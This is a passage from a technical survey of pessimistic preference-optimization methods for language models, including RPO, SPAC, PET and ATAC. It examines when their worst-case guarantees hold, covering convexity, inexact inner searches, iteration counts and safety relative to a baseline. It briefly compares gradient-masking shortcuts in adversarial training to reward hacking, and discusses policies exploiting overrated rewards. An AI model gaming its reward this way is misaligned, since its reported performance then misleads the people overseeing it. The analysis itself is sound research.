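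In the reverse order, the learner first picks one of the rewards, say $(1,0)$. The best policy for that reward always gives the first response and appears to gain $\tfrac12$ over the baseline. If the true reward is $(0,1)$, that policy loses $\tfrac12$, which is the worst any policy can do here. The reversed problem has a value of $\tfrac12$ instead of 0, and more comparisons of other responses won't change this.

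The reversed order can return only policies that are optimal for a single reward in the class, and the even mixture is not optimal for either of these two rewards. Adding a KL term doesn't make the two orders agree. With a uniform reference policy, the reversed order gives the favored response a probability of $\sigma(1/\beta)$, which is 0.99995 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.73 at $\beta=1$. The max-min policy gives it a probability of one half for every $\beta$.

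If the class also contains the average reward, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, the reversed problem selects it, because no policy can beat the baseline under this reward. The reversed problem's value then drops to 0, equal to the max-min value. But if $\beta=0$, every policy is optimal for the average reward, including the one that always gives the first response. A positive $\beta$ breaks the tie in favor of the reference policy. If the reference is uniform, the result is the max-min policy.

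Adding the average reward to the class does not work for every reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the first response 90% of the time and $\beta=0.1$. The reversed order still selects the average reward and returns the reference policy, whose worst relative value is −0.4. The max-min policy is still the even mixture. To recover it, the class must contain the reward $(0.39, 0.61)$, which favors the second response just enough to offset the reference policy's bias toward the first. A convex class contains this reward because it contains every mixture of its members.

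| Rewards in the class ($\beta=0.1$) | Reference probability of first response | Max-min policy | Reversed order | Worst relative value of reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99995 or 0.00005 | −0.5 |
| The same two and their average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The same two and their average | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| All mixtures of the two | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

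The second row also shows that the convex-like property, though sufficient, is not necessary. The two orders agree for that class even though it lacks the property, since none of the three rewards can replace a 3:1 mixture against every policy.

### Do language models meet the conditions?

Liu and colleagues call their conditions mild. They note that the convex-like property holds for any convex reward class, such as linear rewards or, more generally, Lipschitz continuous rewards (functions whose steepness has a fixed limit). Neither example fits RPO well. A linear class requires fixed features, but RPO normally trains the network that computes them.

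The Lipschitz class is convex but too large for the theorem to be useful. For Lipschitz functions of $d$ variables, $\log\mathcal N$, which measures the size of the class, grows like $N^d$. The bound in Theorem 5.3 contains $\sqrt{\log\mathcal N/N}$, so it does not shrink with more data for any $d\ge1$. A sharper analysis could improve the bound, but learning an arbitrary Lipschitz function of many variables requires a lot of data with any method.

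A neural network of fixed size represents a smaller class, but averaging two sets of weights doesn't average the functions they compute. For RPO, the reward is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so the average of two rewards corresponds to the geometric mean of two models' response probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. The class is convex only if the same network can reproduce this mean for every pair of weight settings and every mixing proportion.

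This is hard for a model that writes one token at a time. Suppose two models both start with the token A half the time but almost never continue it in the same way. Nearly every response that starts with A is then very improbable under at least one of them, so their geometric mean may put almost no probability on starting with A. To get the first token right, a network would have to account for how much the two models agree over all possible continuations, which it can't do by averaging their next-token scores.

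The other two conditions are easier to meet. Limiting the size of the weights makes the class compact if the network's output depends continuously on them, and RPO uses a positive $\beta$ by construction.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the convexity condition does not hold in practice for large language models. They also prove that the reversed order can fail for every value of $\eta$, even where the max-min policy succeeds. Their construction resembles the two-reward example. For one prompt, a safe response earns ½ under both rewards in the class, and each reward assigns 1 to a different rare response and 0 to the other. The reference policy gives the safe response half the time and each rare one with probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. With probability at least 6%, the data contain neither rare response, so both rewards fit the data equally well and the learner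 may choose the wrong one.

When that happens and $\beta$ is at most $1/(2\log n)$, RPO loses at least 1/16 relative to always giving the safe response, which the data cover well. With a million comparisons, this range extends to $\beta=0.036$ and includes 0.001, the value from Theorem 5.3. A second prompt in the construction guarantees a loss for larger values of $\beta$ too, but only of about 0.003.

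Later work has kept the condition or listed it as a limitation. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) replaces the KL term with a weighted entropy but assumes the same compactness and convex-like property to swap the order. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) marks RPO's guarantee for general policy classes as "Convex only". It adds that the analysis also needs a policy class expressive enough to contain the best policy among all possible ones.

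*Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a minimax theorem for a class of neural-network policies facing an adversary that chooses the reward. The max-min and min-max values are equal if the adversary's set of rewards is convex. In RPO the same network defines both the policy and the reward, so this result does not remove the difficulty.

The problem is specific to pessimism. Huang and colleagues find it surprising that an online method with the opposite sign on the imitation term has guarantees without convexity. This is probably because an optimistic learner maximizes over both the reward and the policy, and two maximizations can be done in either order.

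### What is left without convexity

Theorem 5.3 itself doesn't need convexity, so it still holds for the max-min policy. For RPO's policy, the same proof gives a weaker result with one additional term. Define

$$s=\Big[G_{\hat r}(\pi_{\hat r})+\frac{\mathcal L(\hat r)}{\eta}\Big]-\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big[G_r(\pi_{\hat r})+\frac{\mathcal L(r)}{\eta}\Big].$$

This is how much lower the policy scores under its own worst reward than under the reward RPO selected. Subtracting the KL penalty from the first bracket gives the value of the reversed problem divided by $\eta$, which is at least the max-min value divided by $\eta$. Therefore, $\pi_{\hat r}$ has a worst-case score at most $s$ below the max-min policy's, and a gap to any comparator of at most the bound of Theorem 5.3 plus $s$.

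If $s=0$, RPO has found a max-min policy, whether or not the class is convex. In the example with only two rewards and $\beta=0$, we have $s=1$, and the extra term makes the bound useless. When the data cover all responses well, only rewards close to the true reward fit the data, and $s$ should become small. But a greedy learner would also do well on such data.

The reversed problem's value also isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound on the policy's value, because it can exceed what the policy achieves in the worst case. In the two-reward example, the reversed problem's value is $\tfrac12$ and the policy's worst-case value is $-\tfrac12$.

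One can test for this failure after training by holding the policy fixed and searching for a reward that fits the comparisons but gives the policy a lower score. This takes one inner minimization instead of one per policy update. Any drop in score that the search finds is a lower bound on $s$. If it finds none, $s$ may still be large, because a search over neural-network weights can miss the worst reward.

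## Does the guarantee hold when the worst reward is found only approximately?

A gradient method can also miss the worst reward when the problem keeps its original max-min order, because it runs for a limited time and may return a reward that is bad for the policy but not the worst one.

### Why the error goes in one direction

Suppose the search returns a reward in the confidence set that gives a policy $\pi$ the relative value $L(\pi)+\varepsilon(\pi)$. The error $\varepsilon(\pi)$ cannot be negative, because no reward in the set gives a value below $L(\pi)$. An imperfect search can therefore only make a policy look safer than it is. The learner picks the policy with the highest $L(\pi)+\varepsilon(\pi)$, which favors policies with large search errors.

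The error is probably largest for poorly covered policies. In the earlier linear example, the best-fitting weights were $(0.5, 0.8)$. The well-covered policy had a worst-case value of 0.4 and the poorly covered one had a worst-case value of −0.2. Suppose the search starts from the best-fitting weights and takes ten gradient steps of length 0.01. For the well-covered policy, the worst weights are only 0.1 away, so the search reaches them and returns 0.4. For the poorly covered policy, they are 1 away, so the search gets a tenth of the way and returns 0.7 instead of −0.2. The learner then chooses the poorly covered policy, as a greedy learner would.

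Something similar happens when researchers train classifiers to withstand small, harmful changes to their inputs. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) examines a shortcut that replaces the search for the most harmful change with a single gradient step. A flexible model can then reach a low training loss either by becoming robust or by making the single step produce harmless changes. The trained models did the latter, so even models without this training could easily classify the changed inputs. The paper compares the effect to reward hacking.

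### What an inner error costs

Jiang and Xie point out that a learner who maximizes a valid lower bound pays only for underestimating the best policy. With an imperfect search, the learner also pays for overestimating the policy it chooses. Call that policy $\tilde\pi$. Then for any comparator $\pi_c$,

$$G_{r^*}(\pi_c)-G_{r^*}(\tilde\pi)\;\le\;G_{r^*}(\pi_c)-L(\tilde\pi)\;\le\;G_{r^*}(\pi_c)-L(\pi_c)+\varepsilon(\tilde\pi)-\varepsilon(\pi_c).$$

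These steps follow the exact proof, except that $\tilde\pi$ maximizes $L+\varepsilon$ instead of $L$. The exact method's bound therefore grows by at most $\varepsilon(\tilde\pi)$. If the search overstated every policy's value equally, the errors would cancel and the method would choose the same policy, but it would report too high a value for it.

In the penalized problem, training minimizes $\eta\,G_r(\pi)+\mathcal L(r)$, which is measured in units of average log-loss. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the amount by which the returned reward misses that minimum. Dividing by $\eta$ converts it into units of reward, so the earlier bound becomes

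$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\frac{C^2\kappa^2\eta}{4}+\frac{\iota^2}{\eta N}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}.$$

Since $\eta$ is of order $1/\sqrt N$, the last term shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ only if $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/N$. With $N=60{,}000$ comparisons, $1/N$ is about 0.00002, but once constants are included, $\varepsilon$ only has to be comparable to $\iota^2/N$, which is 0.0004 for $\iota=5$. The table uses these values of $N$ and $\iota$, a reward range of $R=1$ and the weight chosen without $C$, which gives $\eta\approx0.008$. With no inner error, the bound at $C=1$ is 0.10.

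| Inner error in average log-loss | Amount added to the gap |
|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 0.0025 |
| 0.0004 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 |

These are small errors by the standards of neural-network training. If the losses on single comparisons have a standard deviation of 0.5, a batch of 128 comparisons estimates the average loss only to within about 0.04. Even a search that ignores the policy and returns the best-fitting reward misses the minimum by at most $2\eta$, or 0.016, because relative values lie between −1 and 1 here. You therefore can't tell a pessimistic learner from a greedy one by a training curve that looks flat to two decimal places.

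A larger $\eta$ limits how much the inner error weakens the guarantee, because the error has the same effect on the bound as adding $\varepsilon$ to $\iota^2/N$. With an inner error of 0.001 and a suitably larger $\eta$, 60,000 comparisons give the same guarantee as about 17,600 with a perfect search. At this inner error, more data cannot raise the equivalent number of comparisons above $\iota^2/\varepsilon=25{,}000$.

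Search error disappears when the inner problem's solution has a formula. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives one for rewards that are linear in the output of a fixed encoder, much as Zhu and colleagues did for known features. The formula no longer applies once training also changes the encoder.

### SPAC: a new critic for every policy update

*Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) proposes SPAC, an algorithm for language models that alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy. SPAC builds on *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which treats offline learning as the same kind of game as APPO does.

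In each round $t$, the current policy $\pi_t$ generates one response to every recorded prompt. The critic is a reward model, and its update solves the penalized inner problem for that policy:

$$r_t\in\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big\{\hat G_r(\pi_t)+\lambda\,\mathcal L(r)\big\}.$$

Here $\hat G_r$ is the average reward of the generated responses minus that of reference responses, and $\lambda$ plays the role of $1/\eta$. The policy update then multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its new reward:

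$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(a\mid x)\,e^{r_t(x,a)/\gamma}.$$

A larger $\gamma$ means smaller steps. After $T$ rounds, the algorithm returns the uniform mixture of all its policies, which draws one of them at random for each response.

The mixture can do better in the worst case than every policy in it, as the previous section's example shows with only two rewards, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Suppose the first policy gives the first response with probability 0.88. The critic picks $(0,1)$, and with $\gamma=1/4$ the update lowers that probability to 0.12. The critic then picks $(1,0)$, the update raises the probability back to 0.88, and the cycle repeats. Each of these policies has a worst-case relative value of −0.38, but their mixture gives each response half the time and is the max-min policy. RPO cannot find this policy with the same two rewards.

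SPAC's guarantee therefore doesn't require a convex reward class. The proof splits the gap of each policy into three parts:

$$\big[G_{r^*}(\pi_c)-G_{r_t}(\pi_c)\big]+\big[G_{r_t}(\pi_c)-G_{r_t}(\pi_t)\big]+\big[G_{r_t}(\pi_t)-G_{r^*}(\pi_t)\big].$$

The outer brackets lead to the penalized bound, as before. The middle bracket is the policy's regret, or how far it falls short of the comparator under the current reward. Multiplicative updates keep the average regret small for any sequence of bounded rewards, even if the critic's search for them was inaccurate.

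The resulting theorem compares the mixture with the optimal policy $\pi^*$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most of order

$$\frac{C\kappa\,\iota}{\sqrt N}+\frac{R\,\iota}{\sqrt N}+R\sqrt{\frac{c_{\mathrm{KL}}}{T}},$$

where $c_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence of $\pi^*$ from the initial policy, averaged over prompts, and $\iota$ here depends on the size of the policy class. The first term is linear in $C$ because the prescribed $\lambda$ contains $C$. SPAC's version of $C$ averages squared errors over responses, so it is never smaller than Zhan and colleagues' coefficient, in which errors on different responses can cancel.

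The proof omits a factor of $\kappa^2$ when it converts errors in reward into log-loss. Restoring the factor leaves the bound unchanged if $\lambda$ is $\kappa^2$ times the prescribed value.

Ji and colleagues assume that the true reward is in the class, that all rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, and that the data cover the optimal policy. They don't state a separate assumption about the solver, but their algorithm defines $r_t$ as the exact minimizer, and the bound on the third bracket relies on this. If the critic misses its minimum by $\alpha_t$ in round $t$, the bound for the mixture grows by the average of the $\alpha_t$. *Solving Robust MDPs through No-Regret Dynamics* (2023) likewise bounds the regret of a best-responding player whose solver is accurate only to within $\alpha$. Kang and Oh's proof for APPO also assumes exact minimization. Its approximation error covers the difference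 between a finite sample and the true distribution, but not a failure to minimize on the sample.

### One network instead of two

The policy update is impossible to compute exactly for a language model, because it would have to reweight every possible response. Ji and colleagues avoid it with the substitution behind DPO. They write the critic as $r_t=\gamma\log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$ plus a term that cancels in every reward difference. The critic's problem then becomes a loss for the next policy:

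$$\pi_{t+1}\in\arg\min_\pi\;\frac1N\sum_j\gamma\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x_j)}{\pi_t(y_j\mid x_j)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'_j\mid x_j)}{\pi_t(y'_j\mid x_j)}\right]+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi;\pi_t).$$

Here $y_j$ is the current policy's response, $y'_j$ is the reference response, and the DPO loss uses $\pi_t$ as its reference policy. Training lowers the probability of the model's own responses relative to the recorded ones while fitting the comparisons. Each round needs only one training run and no separate reward model.

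This version computes the multiplicative update exactly, because any new policy defines a reward for which it is the correct update. All the search error is therefore in the critic, and training must still find the global minimum of a nonconvex loss. The reward class now consists of the log-ratios between available policies and $\pi_t$, so it changes each round. The true reward must be in the class every round, so the network must be able to represent the policy obtained by updating each $\pi_t$ with the true reward.

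The assumption that rewards are bounded matters here too. If $y_j$ does not appear in the comparisons, the loss can fall without limit as the probability of $y_j$ approaches zero. In their experiments, Ji and colleagues pass the first term through a log-sigmoid function, which keeps the term from becoming too negative and lets them use a much smaller $\lambda$. The modified critic no longer solves the problem in the theorem, because it stops lowering a response's reward once that reward is well below those of the recorded responses.

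### How many iterations the theory requires

When the initial policy is uniform, the divergence $c_{\mathrm{KL}}$ in the optimization term $R\sqrt{c_{\mathrm{KL}}/T}$ is at most $\log|\mathcal A|$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible responses. With 1,000 tokens per response and a vocabulary of 32,000, $\log|\mathcal A|=1{,}000\times\log 32{,}000\approx10{,}400$. At this upper bound, reducing the term to $0.1R$ takes $T=100\,c_{\mathrm{KL}}$ iterations, or about a million. Each iteration includes a full minimization over rewards.

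Starting from a trained language model reduces this number.

| Initial policy and comparator | Divergence in the bound | Iterations for an error of $0.1R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform start, any comparator | 10,400 | 1,040,000 |
| One 1,000-token response per prompt, with an average log-probability per token of $\log\tfrac12$ | 693 | 69,300 |
| Comparator with a KL divergence of 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
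| Comparator with a KL divergence of 10 | 10 | 1,000 |

The constants in Ji and colleagues' proof multiply all of these numbers by 8. APPO's bound is much worse for long responses because it treats every token as a separate decision. Its optimization term is $RH\sqrt{\log|\mathcal A|/T}$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is now the vocabulary size. For $H=1{,}000$ tokens, an error of $0.1R$ requires about a billion iterations, 1,000 times as many as when the whole response is treated as one action.

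Ji and colleagues ran three iterations, each time training a 7-billion-parameter model for two epochs on a different third of about 60,000 comparisons. With $T=3$, the optimization term exceeds $2R$, the largest possible gap, for any comparator whose KL divergence is above 12.

The slow rate comes partly from the small updates, not only from the proof. With the prescribed $\gamma$ of about $R\sqrt{T/c_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, each update raises a response's log-probability by at most $2\sqrt{c_{\mathrm{KL}}/T}$. Three updates can raise it by at most about 91, while reaching the single-response comparator in the table requires an increase of 693. Larger steps would reach it in fewer updates, but the regret bound would be too weak to be useful.

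The experiments with APPO used 250,000 gradient steps on simulated robot-control tasks. Each step changes the value and policy networks slightly instead of solving the inner problem, so it is not an iteration in the theorem's sense either.

### Deploying the mixture or a single policy

The theorem applies to the mixture, so a developer would have to keep every policy. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a million of them would take 14 petabytes. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) lists this storage and computation as a general drawback of methods that rely on averages. Averaging the networks' weights into a single model would not produce the mixture. The guarantee in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (2017) also holds for a distribution over solutions, which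 one can average into a single solution if the solution space and the loss are convex.

Ji and colleagues tested each policy separately. The starting model averaged 60.1 on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and the three trained policies scored 63.1, 64.4 and 64.5, compared with 62.0 for DPO. Drawing one of the four SPAC models at random for each question would give an expected average of 63.0, so the last policy did better than a mixture would have. But these benchmarks do not measure the reward that the theorem is about. Ji and colleagues also report a loss near zero in the third round and infer that SPAC is close to convergence. However, this is the modified loss, and a low value is little evidence about the worst reward in the original problem.

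With an exact critic, a single policy is probably enough. The penalized worst-case value is a concave function of the response probabilities, and each critic gives a direction for increasing it. *Exact convergence rate of the last iterate in subgradient methods* (2023) shows that for ordinary gradient-type steps on such functions, with the best constant step size, the last iterate's error bound is only $\sqrt{1+\log(T)/4}$ times the best achievable bound, or about 2.1 times after a million steps. SPAC's steps are multiplicative, so the result doesn't apply directly.

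The learner can also choose a single policy using the scores the critic already computes. The critic's minimum in round $t$ is the penalized score of $\pi_t$, up to a constant and sampling error. By the regret bound, the average of these scores is at most the optimization term below the comparator's score. The highest score is at least the average, so the policy with the highest score has the same guarantee as the mixture. If the critic is inexact, however, that policy may be the one for which the search failed most. Its bound then contains its own search error, whereas the mixture's bound contains only the average error.

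The last policy is also less reliable when the critic improves gradually instead of finding its minimum in each round. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that in many zero-sum games, the players' actual strategies end up close to deterministic even though the equilibrium requires mixing. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a technique that makes the last strategy equal to the running average of an earlier method's strategies, but it requires payoffs that are linear in each player's strategy, and the log-loss in the critic's objective is not linear in the reward.

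Some methods guarantee the last policy in a related setting, where two policies compete to produce the preferred response. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) proves that the last policy converges quickly without an inner optimization when policies store a separate number for each response. In experiments on the same kind of game, *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) finds that three methods with an inner optimization failed despite an extensive search for good settings, because that optimization was slow and unstable.

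### PET: training the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, aim for a single reward model that any later training can safely maximize. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it on the problem

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\Big\{\max_{\pi\in\Pi_n}G_r(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathcal L(r)\Big\}.$$

Each policy in $\Pi_n$ draws $n$ responses from a fixed model and returns the one with the highest reward, a method called rejection sampling or best-of-$n$ sampling. For a given $r$, the best policy in the set ranks responses by $r$ itself, since every policy chooses from $n$ responses drawn from the same model. The inner maximization therefore needs no training. In each step, PET draws 64 responses to a prompt and lowers the score of the top one relative to a reference response, while still fitting the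 comparisons.

The theorem has the same form as Liu and colleagues' bound, with the factor $C^2+1$ but without the KL term, and it holds for any well-covered comparator in $\Pi_n$. It assumes that training solves the problem exactly. PET uses stochastic gradient descent, and Xu, Kang and colleagues do not prove that it converges. They observe that the fine-tuned model predicts preferences as well as the original and take this as a sign that it is the most pessimistic model with such a low loss. But the model would also fit well if a short search had barely moved the reward from its starting point.

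Even an exact solution would leave a gap in the proof. PET chooses the reward first, as RPO does, but the proof assumes that the learned reward $\hat r$ is the worst one for the learned policy. This assumption fails in the two-reward example, where the policy's relative value is about ½ under the chosen reward and about −½ under the other. The bound therefore needs the extra term $s$ from the previous section, which also covers any error in the search. Dropping the KL term makes the problem harder to rule out, because nothing then breaks ties between policies.

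In the experiments, 1-billion-parameter models summarized Reddit posts, and a larger language model compared their summaries with human-written ones. Best-of-64 sampling won 39.2% of comparisons with the pessimistic reward and 32.0% with the ordinary one. The next table gives the results for policies trained on each reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without KL penalty | KL divergence |
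|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic (PET) | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |

Without a KL penalty, training worked well on the pessimistic reward but failed on the ordinary one. The best summarization results for the two rewards were nearly the same, so PET's main benefit was removing the need for a KL penalty. In direct comparisons over two random seeds, PET's policy beat RPO's 62% of the time and DPO's 51% of the time.

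The theorem does not cover the policy that won 40.8%. A best-of-64 policy has a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from the model it samples from, and PET lowers scores only for responses that this sampling produces. PPO reached a divergence of 114 from the reference policy, where it could have found overrated responses that best-of-64 sampling almost never produces.

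## Is the learned policy still at least as good as the baseline?

The guarantees so far compare the learned policy with a policy that the data cover, and they weaken as coverage gets worse. Safety relative to the baseline is a more modest goal, requiring only that the learned policy be no worse than the policy whose reward the objective subtracts. This guarantee survives the change from a constraint to a penalty fairly well, because the coverage term drops out of its proof.

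### The baseline as comparator

For the exact method, the earlier argument fits on one line:

$$0 = L(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}) \;\le\; L(\hat\pi) \;\le\; G_{r^*}(\hat\pi).$$

The baseline's advantage over itself is zero, and the last step holds only if $r^*$ is in the confidence set. Zhan and colleagues get the same result from their main theorem, because the coverage coefficient $C$ is zero when the comparator is the baseline.

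The penalized method scores a policy by

$$S(\pi)=\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{G_r(\pi)+\frac{\mathcal L(r)-\mathcal L_{\min}}{\eta}\Big\}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\mathcal L_{\min}$ is the lowest average log-loss in the reward class. For the baseline, $G_r$ is zero under every reward, so the best-fitting reward attains the minimum and only the KL term remains. The learned policy scores at least as high, and $r^*$ is one of the candidates in its own minimum. Therefore

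$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\le\; S(\hat\pi)\;\le\; G_{r^*}(\hat\pi)+\frac{\mathcal L(r^*)-\mathcal L_{\min}}{\eta}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

and rearranging gives

$$-G_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\mathcal L(r^*)-\mathcal L_{\min}}{\eta}+\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

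The left-hand side is the shortfall, the amount by which the learned policy's true reward falls below the baseline's. The same inequality follows from an intermediate step in Liu and colleagues' proof if we use the baseline as the comparator.

With high probability, the true reward's average loss exceeds the minimum by at most about $\iota^2/N$. If we ignore the KL term and choose $\eta$ without knowing $C$, the learned policy falls short of the baseline by at most $\kappa\iota/(2\sqrt N)$, which is the earlier penalized bound with $C=0$. For a million comparisons, $R=1$ and $\iota=5$, this bound is 0.013, compared with 1.28 against a comparator with $C=10$ for the same data and weight.

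The factor $\kappa$ appears here only because the formula for $\eta$ contains it. A designer who cared only about safety could keep $\eta$ constant, and the first term would then shrink like $1/N$. But with a constant $\eta$, the gap to better policies would not shrink.

The other relaxations have similar bounds. Under Kang and Oh's absolute-error penalty, the baseline's score is again zero, and the shortfall is at most $\lambda\varepsilon_N$, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the fitted reward's typical error on the data. An inexact search for the worst reward adds the search error divided by $\eta$. RPO, which reverses the order of the two problems, adds the term $s$, which can be large. In the earlier example with two rewards, RPO's policy can fall ½ below the baseline.

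### A small confidence set and a small weight fail differently

Suppose there are two responses, $a$ and $b$, and the baseline always answers $b$. The true reward of $a$ is 0.2 lower than that of $b$, but in an unlucky sample of 100 comparisons, $a$ wins 55. The chance of 55 or more wins is about 3%. The reward class allows any reward difference between −1 and 1, and $\beta$ is zero.

The exact method needs a slack of 2.0 to keep the true reward in its set. With a slack below 0.5, every reward in the set favors $a$, so the learner always answers $a$ and loses the full 0.2. Above 0.5, the set contains a reward that favors $b$, so the learner stays with the baseline. Between 0.5 and 2.0, the learner is safe even though the set excludes $r^*$, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

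The penalized learner instead answers $a$ with probability $0.05/\eta$, up to a maximum of 1.

| Weight $\eta$ | Probability of $a$ | True shortfall | Bound on the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A weight that is too small by a factor of 2 therefore at most doubles the shortfall, whereas the learner can lose the whole guarantee if the slack is slightly too small. But a large enough slack eliminates the shortfall, which no finite weight does in this example.

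The penalty also works better when the reward class does not quite contain $r^*$. If some reward in the class is within $\epsilon$ of $r^*$ for every response, the bound on the shortfall rises by about $2\epsilon+\epsilon^2/(2\eta)$. For $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\eta=0.008$, the value used earlier for 60,000 comparisons, the increase is about 0.26. But the prescribed $\eta$ shrinks as the number of comparisons $N$ grows, so the second term grows like $\sqrt N$. With 6 million comparisons, the increase is about 1.7 and the bound is useless. The exact method has the same problem, because more data eventually exclude the nearly correct reward from its confidence set.

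### Robust policy improvement

In offline reinforcement learning with observed rewards, this kind of safety is called robust policy improvement. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* introduced the term to mean that, across a wide, known range of hyperparameter settings, the learned policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data. Its algorithm, ATAC, trains a critic to make the current policy look worse than the data-collecting policy, and penalizes the critic for violating the Bellman equation on the data. The weight $\beta$ multiplies this data-fit penalty, so it corresponds to $1/\eta$ here, not to the KL coefficient.

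The paper's strongest result holds for any $\beta\ge0$, but it assumes that the data are unlimited, the learner solves the game exactly, the policy class contains the data-collecting policy, and the critic class can represent the true value function of every policy in the policy class. The true value function then has no Bellman error, so its penalty is zero for every $\beta$. Similarly, with unlimited comparisons, $r^*$ attains the lowest loss, so the first term of our bound is zero for every positive $\eta$.

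For $N$ samples, ATAC's shortfall is at most of order

$$\frac{V}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}+\frac{\beta V^2 d}{(1-\gamma)N}+\text{optimization error},$$

where $V$ bounds the values, $d$ measures the size of the two classes and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The statistical error vanishes as long as $\beta$ grows more slowly than $N$. Translated into our notation, this says that $\eta$ must shrink more slowly than $1/N$, and the $1/\sqrt N$ prescribed by Liu and colleagues satisfies it. A constant $\lambda$ in the Lagrangian version does not.

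The range also suggests a way to tune $\beta$. At $\beta=0$ the critic ignores the observed rewards and ATAC only imitates the data-collecting policy. A designer can start there, raise $\beta$ step by step and deploy each policy to test it, stopping when performance drops. None of the tested policies should be much worse than the data-collecting policy. In simulated control of a one-legged robot, ATAC improved on that policy for almost all values of $\beta$ except very large ones. In one data set the range ran from 0.01 to 10.

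On recordings of human demonstrations, however, ATAC did much worse than the demonstrators, even with a well-tuned $\beta$. It scored 53.1 against the demonstrators' 207.8 in a pen-manipulation task, and 0.1 against their 86.1 in an object-relocation task. The paper suggests that the policy class did not contain the demonstrators' behavior, because people may act on what happened earlier while the trained policies saw only the current state. This is plausible, since plain imitation also failed, scoring 34.4 and 0.0. A language model conditions on the whole text so far, so it avoids this mismatch, but it may still be too small to reproduce the baseline.

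### Does the baseline need to be covered by the data?

ATAC's guarantee is relative to the policy that collected the data. *ARMOR* (Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2022) extends it to any baseline, whether or not the data cover it. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives a practical version of the method and a small example in which an agent starts in the middle of five cells. The leftmost cell gives a reward of 0.1 and the rightmost gives a reward of 1, but the data contain only moves to the left. The baseline always moves right. The learner cannot rule out that moving right is better, so it copies the baseline and gets the higher reward.

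Their proof is the one-line argument above, with models of the environment in place of rewards. It requires the true model to be in the set, the policy class to contain the baseline, and the learner to be able to query the baseline for an action in any state. Coverage of the baseline matters only for the guarantee against other policies, whose bound contains one coefficient for the comparator and another for the baseline.

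Comparisons behave the same way. The table gives the coefficient $C$ for the best policy in the earlier three-response example, which always answers $a$. Both responses in each pair are drawn from the reference policy (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), and the reward class allows any reward.

| Baseline | $C$ for always answering $a$ |
|---|---|
| The reference policy | 0.78 |
| Always $b$ | 1.49 |
| Always $c$ | 2.47 |
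| Always $c$, with its reference probability lowered to 0.001 | 22.4 |

The safety bound has no such coefficient, so without a KL term it is the same in all four rows. Liu and colleagues' requirement that the data cover the baseline is therefore needed for improvement but not for safety.

### Preferred responses as the baseline

One advantage of Liu and colleagues' baseline, the preferred responses, is that the data always cover it. Every preferred response is one of the two in its pair, so a response can be at most twice as common among the preferred responses as in the data overall.

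This choice also makes the guarantee stronger, because the learned policy must be no worse than the preferred responses, which are better on average than the policy that generated the pairs. In the three-response example, the reference policy has an expected true reward of 0.675. If people compare many pairs drawn from it, the preferred responses average 0.726 and the rejected ones 0.624.

Barla and colleagues object that designers often don't know the distribution behind their data. They argue that using the preferred responses as a baseline implies knowing this distribution, and conclude that RPO loses its guarantee when it is unknown. For example, UltraFeedback, the data set of about 60,000 prompts that Liu and colleagues used for one of their two models, contains responses from a pool of language models that includes GPT-4. Someone training a smaller model on this data cannot look up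 the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to its responses.

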